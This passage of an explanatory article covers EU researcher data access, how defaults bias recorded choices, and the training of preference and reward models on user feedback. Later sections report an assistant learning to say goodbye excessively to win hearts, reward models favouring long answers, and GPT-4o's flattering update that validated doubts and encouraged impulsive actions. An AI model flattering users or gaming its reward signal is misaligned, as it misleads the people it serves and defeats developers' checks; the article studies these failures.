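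Under the rules, a company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, such as trade secrets, although the regulator may require tighter security. But it can ask to change a request because the data doesn't exist. If a platform never stored which default each user had, researchers can't use the law to recover that information.

Researchers apply through a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, normally within 80 working days. For many large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the deciding regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the possible next steps are requests for amendment, mediation and a data access agreement.

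Goanta and Iamnitchi describe an early refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. On October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content after Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026, finding that the application failed five of seven requirements. The team had not proved its status as researchers, partly because it had submitted documents in the wrong language. It had also given too little detail about security and too little justification for the data and time periods it wanted. They accept much of the blame and say they applied before the regulators had published some of their guidance.

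The requirement to justify time periods could be especially hard to meet for researchers reconstructing a platform's design, because they can't easily explain why they need data from particular weeks if they don't know when a default changed. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, which may help, but the catalogues don't have to be complete.

Researchers had filed almost 50 data requests by May 20, 2026, but none had obtained data, according to a European Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The official said the process was improving. On May 19, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

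Researchers who need only public data apply directly to the platform. The research blog snurb.info reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Commission's 2025 fine against X was partly about data access, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) discuss in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Public data can include posts and like counts, but it generally doesn't include the screen each person saw when they pressed the like button.

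## Training preference models on choices with recorded context

Many recorded choices are used to train preference models, which are statistical models that predict which option people prefer. Recommender systems use them to rank videos, and AI developers use them to score a chatbot's answers during training. If the data omit the default and the options available for each choice, the model learns only what people chose on the screens they saw, and its estimates of their preferences can include the effect of the default.

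### How choices become scores

Most preference models give each option a score, called its utility, and treat a choice as the result of the scores plus some random noise. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, trace this idea back to work by Thurstone in 1927. Under a common assumption about the noise, the chance that someone chooses A over B is

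P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

In a logit model, the log-odds of A (the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's) equal A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, A's chance is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

A program fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 of 100 viewers chose A over B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is about 1. For a chatbot, a neural network calculates the score from the text of the conversation, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged. Developers call this preference model a reward model, and train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

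Some people's choices are noisier than others'. Wang and Zaman asked 42 students and 164 paid online workers to choose between pairs of films, musicians and other familiar things. The online workers, whom nobody supervised, answered in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 for the students, and their choices were closer to random. Wang and Zaman therefore gave each user an engagement term and used response times to help estimate it. But a quick choice isn't always careless. The students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and about 89% of them chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *The Godfather* and *Titanic*, where opinion was more evenly divided.

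### Adding a term for the default

A default usually pushes people in one direction, so an analyst can't treat it as random noise. The simplest correction gives it a term of its own:

log-odds of yes = u + δd

Here d is +1 if yes is the default and −1 if no is, u is the preference, and δ is the strength of the default. In Goldin and Reck's example, 40% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. The log-odds are ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 and ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, so u − δ = −0.41 and u + δ = 0.62. Therefore u is about 0.11 and δ is about 0.51. For a choice without a default, d is 0 and the share is 1/(1 + exp(−0.11)), or about 53%, which matches the result from the consistent-chooser formula.

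If every customer had faced opt-out, the analyst would know only that u + δ = 0.62. Customers might like sharing (u = 0.62, δ = 0) or dislike it but follow a strong default (u = −0.5, δ = 1.12). Both would produce 65% consent, however many customers were in the log. A fitting program may still give an answer. Many programs penalise large values to keep a model simple, which here would split the total evenly, making u and δ about 0.31 each. The resulting default-free share of 58% would come from the penalty, not from customers' choices.

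The two methods can also disagree. As a stress test, both can be applied to European consent rates for organ donation, which averaged about 15% in opt-in countries and 98% in opt-out countries. The logit model gives a default-free share of about 75%, and the consistent-chooser formula gives 88%. Neither figure estimates how many Europeans want to donate, because the rates compare different countries.

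The answers differ because the methods handle people who follow the default in different ways. In the stress test, these people are 83% of the population. The formula leaves them out and uses only the remaining 17%, of whom 15 in 17 (88%) say yes. That 88% would apply to everyone if the followers had the same preferences as the rest, for example because they had never noticed the question. The logit model instead implies that people follow a default when their preference is too weak to outweigh it. People with weak preferences are more evenly divided, and under the model about 72% of followers lean towards yes.

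With rates of 40% under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, the choice of method hardly matters, because only a quarter of customers follow the default and the two rates are similarly far from 50%. At 15% and 98%, both the choice of method and small errors in the data matter a great deal. For example, if 1% of people refused under opt-out instead of 2%, the formula would give 94% and the logit model 81%.

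Setting d to 0 also assumes that the log-odds of a choice with no default are halfway between the log-odds under the two defaults. The early experiments that included a group with no default can test this.

| Experiment | Yes, if no is the default | Yes, if yes is the default | Logit estimate without a default | Consistent-chooser formula | Actual result without a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
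| Health surveys, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 89.2% | 78% | 85% | 88.5% |
| Health surveys, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 76.9% | 62% | 66% | 70.8% |
| Organ donation (imagined move to a new state) | 42% | 82% | 64% | 70% | 79% |

The groups were small, but the logit estimate is too low each time, by 9 to 15 percentage points. In the first row, a default of no reduced the log-odds by 1.64, while a default of yes raised them by only 0.07. A model with a separate term for each default would fit better, but fitting it requires data from some users who chose without a default.

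### Content watched on impulse

A model with a single default term also gives the default the same effect on every option, but autoplay may affect some videos more than others. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a theory of why this might happen and how a company could learn from it.

They model each user as having a reflective side and an impulsive side, and count the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side wants more and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. For someone who uses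 the service at all,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The terms with p cover the items that people watch after they would have liked to stop. Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. Sessions then average five items, with a benefit of 5. The company could raise the average to nine items by finding videos that people want more of, which would raise q to 8/9 and the benefit to 9. It could instead reach nine items by making the videos harder to resist, which would raise p to 0.8 but lower the benefit to 1. If p rose to 5/6, sessions would average ten items and the benefit would be zero. Above that, the benefit would be negative, and a user who foresaw this would stop visiting.

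Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that design changes can help distinguish these cases. Autoplay probably raises p, because it gives the reflective side fewer chances to intervene. If a company introduces autoplay and views of celebrity gossip rise much more than views of science videos, it could reasonably conclude that people watch gossip more impulsively than science. In a logit model, the analyst would estimate a separate default term for each kind of video and be more cautious about counting plays where that term is large.

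This inference depends on an assumption about what autoplay does, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't establish it. Gossip videos might just be shorter, so that autoplay saves viewers more button presses per hour. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on real users. In the Netflix autoplay experiment, switching autoplay off shortened sessions without significantly changing the time between them, which fits a fall in p. But about half of those who had switched it off planned to turn it back on, which would be surprising if autoplay mainly made them watch things they didn't want.

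For more evidence, the company could ask people after a session whether the time was well spent, or check whether many leave as soon as the app suggests a break. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content may have become harder to resist without becoming more valuable.

### When the model assumes the wrong options

A model can also go wrong because it compares the chosen option with the wrong alternatives. With more than two options, the logit formula becomes

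chance of choosing c = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

β measures how reliably people choose the best option. When there is only one option, the formula gives 100% whatever its value. The free-plan viewer who could open only v8820 would therefore teach the model nothing about the rest of the catalogue, as should be the case. If the analyst enters the whole catalogue instead, the model learns that this viewer prefers v8820 to thousands of videos they couldn't play.

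In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors in simulations. A simulated person had a limited set of routes across a grid that contained lava, and demonstrated the best one. A simulated robot then inferred how much the person disliked lava and delay, but assumed that the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the real set.

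| What the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route in either set? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real options and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real options and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real options and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real options and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set, because the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants.

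A preference model can learn the wrong ranking when the analyst is mistaken about which options were on screen. Suppose a viewer likes video C best, then A, then B. The screen offers only A and B, and the viewer picks A. If the analyst assumes the options were A and C, the model wrongly learns that the viewer prefers A to C. If the analyst assumes all three were offered, the model makes the same mistake but also correctly learns that the viewer prefers A to B.

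Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. That is sensible for a robot that has to guess what the options were, although they drew most of their option sets at random and acknowledge that this isn't realistic. When a log records the options, the analyst should use the recorded list, because adding options that weren't available can still mislead the model. Even the recorded list may include options the person never noticed. In the paper's opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper pack nearby. Similarly, a viewer may have looked at only four of the twelve thumbnails on the home screen.

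### Four uses of context fields

Suppose a company randomly gives opt-in to 1,800 customers and opt-out to 200, and gets the same consent rates of 40% and 65%. Its log contains 720 + 130 = 850 agreements, or 42.5%. Different uses of the recorded default lead to different estimates of how many people prefer sharing:

| Use of the recorded default | Estimate | Main cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
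| Ignore it | 42.5% | None | The more common default dominates |
| Condition on it | 53% | Every row needs the field, and the default must vary | The model may have the wrong form for the default's effect |
| Reweight the rows | 52.5% | Rare designs count heavily, so estimates are noisier | The defaults' own effects remain |
| Keep only choices against the default | 91%, or 53% with reweighting | The analyst discards 1,210 of the 2,000 rows | People with weak preferences are missing |
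| Randomise the default for a small group | Supplies the 40% and 65% for the other methods | Some users get a setting they wouldn't have chosen | The group or period may be unusual |

Conditioning means giving the model the default as an input during training, then setting that input to "none" for predictions. It uses every row, and the analyst can add the wording, the options and the user's plan in the same way. But if the company had applied the opt-out default only to new accounts, the estimated effect of the default would also include differences between new and old customers.

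Reweighting uses the recorded probability of each design. In this example, each opt-out customer counts nine times as much as each opt-in customer, so 200 people determine half of the result. This corrects for who saw which default, but the result is just the average of the two consent rates. It is close to 53% only because the two rates are about equally far from 50%. With consent rates of 15% and 98%, it would be 56.5%, far below the other two estimates. Reweighting is therefore better suited to correcting the mix of users than to removing the effect of a default.

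Keeping only choices against the default, because they took effort, can give badly wrong results when one default is more common. Of the 1,800 opt-in customers, 720 agreed, and of the 200 opt-out customers, 70 refused, so 91% of the remaining rows are agreements. If the company had only ever used opt-in, every remaining row would be an agreement. Reweighting brings the estimate back to 53%, the consistent-chooser result. The method also fails if the company pestered people into leaving the default, as some banks did with overdraft cover.

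Randomising the default for a small group provides the variation that the other methods need. With 10,000 people under each default, the margin of error for the difference in consent would be about 1.3 percentage points. A service with ten million users would need only 0.2% of them. Companies already run larger tests of other changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes tests that compared AI models, typically with 10% of traffic randomly assigned to each version.

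The ethical objection is that some people will get a setting they would have refused, and the experiment works partly because they don't notice. If the setting shares their private data, the company has shared it without their real agreement, and changing the setting back may not undo the harm. Under EU law, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to tracking cookies.

The objection is weaker for a setting such as autoplay, which people can easily change back. The company already chooses a default for everyone without asking, and neither default is clearly worse for all users. For sensitive settings, the company could compare a default of "no" with requiring users to choose. This wouldn't measure the effect of a default of "yes". It would show what people choose without a default, and nobody would give up data by doing nothing.

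### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Chatbot feedback also has a default, because an answer gets no rating unless the user gives one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI assistant in which users could hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. About 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train new versions of the assistant.

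Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Giving the reward model a moderate weight in training raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised hearts by 28%, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%.

The assistant also started saying goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% at the larger weight, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every reply, most often when the user's messages were unclear. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model had therefore learned when users give hearts as well as what they like. Including each message's position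 in its input might have helped, although a company can't know which message is the last until the user has left.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports the same problem with thumbs-up ratings, and several others. Users often rated the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could raise its accuracy by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. The developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up and used the predictions only as an extra score when selecting training examples.

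OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how flattering the model would have been without the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at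 once.

The A/B tests before release had looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people reward agreeable answers, a flattering model will score well in both training and testing, so the tests were a poor check on the training.

Recording more context would probably not have solved this. A record of the screen can help explain why someone pressed a button, but many users may have sincerely liked the flattering answers when they read them. Correcting for the interface would not fix that, just as it does not fix a misunderstanding that occurs under every default. OpenAI needed a different measure, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later.

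### Learning from silence and follow-up messages

Most chat logs have far more unrated answers than rated ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to use both. Their example is a user copying an answer, which they treat as the product of two things:

copied = (user liked the answer) × (user acts on answers they like)

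An answer that nobody copied may be bad, or it may be good but give people no reason to copy it, as is common in casual conversation. The method trains one network to estimate the chance that the user liked an answer and another to estimate the chance that they would act. It uses both estimates to judge how likely the user is to have liked each uncopied answer.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets of rated answers, hiding many of the positive ratings to imitate users who don't respond. On one dataset, an uncorrected model, which counted every missing response as a dislike, explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings. Standard reweighting explained 6%, and the new method explained 31%. On the other two datasets, reweighting did slightly better than the uncorrected model. The new method did best on all three.

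These results come from simulated feedback, and the method has a problem similar to that of an unvarying default. If users copy 20% of some type of answer, they may like all of them and copy one in five, or like one in five and copy all of those. The log shows only the product of the two rates. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but a real log may not be enough to check them. Recording something that affects copying but not liking, such as a randomly varied position for the copy button, would help.

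Developers can also learn from how users reply to a model's answers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used about 14,000 chatbot conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from the public WildChat collection. If a user replies, for example, "I said YES or NO only", the method measures how that complaint changes the probability the model gives to each word of its earlier answer. It then trains the model to be less likely to write the words whose probability fell.

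One model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. A smaller model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but that model got worse at hard maths and coding questions. The training data left out about 6,000 conversations in which the user never replied to the first answer, so the method learns only from users who replied. The others may have been satisfied or may have given up.

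Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of these replies improved a model on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones. Company chat logs may leave out people who opted out of training.

### What released datasets contain

No released dataset appears to have all the context fields that these corrections need. The recommendation datasets from Spotify and ZOZOTOWN, for example, have some of them but not the interface version. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the WildChat data don't include the probabilities that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to the words in their answers. An unbiased correction would have needed these probabilities, so the researchers used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased.

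A company could make the chat data it releases more useful by including, for each answer, whether the rating buttons were visible, whether the app had asked for a rating, and the chance that this user would get this model. It should also include the unrated answers, because analysts can't calculate how often people rate answers from the rated ones alone.
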